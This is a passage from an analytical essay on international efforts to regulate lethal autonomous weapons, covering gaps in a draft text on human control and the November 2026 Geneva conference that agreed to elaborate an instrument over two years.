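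The draft also does not say what a weapon should do when it loses its control link. One state could program its drones to abort and another could let them choose new targets, and both could claim to have exercised judgement in advance. The 2012 American clause shows that a default is not hard to write. A similar clause covering every weapon that normally has a link would at least stop jamming from turning a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one in mid-flight.

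The word "context" could still allow arguments based on danger to operators. Canada said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. A commander whose crews are dying will argue that their danger is one of those circumstances. The draft does not rule this out or specify how much weight that danger should carry against the danger to civilians, so the old dispute over what is "feasible" would recur over the meaning of "context".

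Some delegations wanted stricter rules. In January 2026, the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will described a consultation at which one delegation called for a ban on any system that does not allow meaningful human control. Panama argued in September that the spread of such weapons made a limit more urgent. Governments often write rules because somebody has started doing what they want to stop, so the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia drone do not prove that the norm has failed.

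### The conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations was broad before the conference met. In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the convention's members to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiations", and 156 states backed the resolution. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 42 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. But in March 2026 the chair of the expert talks acknowledged that states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement. When the experts finished in September, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called their text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

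Russia delayed the start of the conference in Geneva on 16 November in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). After five days and a final night of bargaining, the 128 states agreed on 21 November to begin "elaborating" an international instrument over the next two years. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026) reports that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. A majority wanted a legally binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, opposed one.

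Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on weapons that kill without a final human order, according to a Swiss report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That is about three quarters of the members, but the body does not decide by vote, so a majority is not enough.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate a significant step forward. The campaigners called it watered down, and ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Both descriptions seem fair. The members have agreed to write an instrument, after failing in 2021 to agree even to move toward one, but they have not agreed that it will be binding. Two years is also a long time in this war. Rubicon grew to about 5,000 people less than two years after it was founded.

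Thöni said that the coming talks would have to settle which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may only regulate. An agreement could therefore cover only some targets and places. For example, states could prohibit silent weapons that search for people but allow interceptors or weapons that attack radars at sea. Armies already seem to be making this distinction, so such an agreement might be easier to keep than a general promise of human control. It would also place the fewest limits on the states that most want to avoid them.

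States that want stronger rules could write their own treaty outside the convention, where no state could veto it. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, and neither the United States nor Russia joined. The treaty still led most countries to give up a weapon they had considered ordinary, though some of the members closest to Russia later decided that staying in it was too dangerous.
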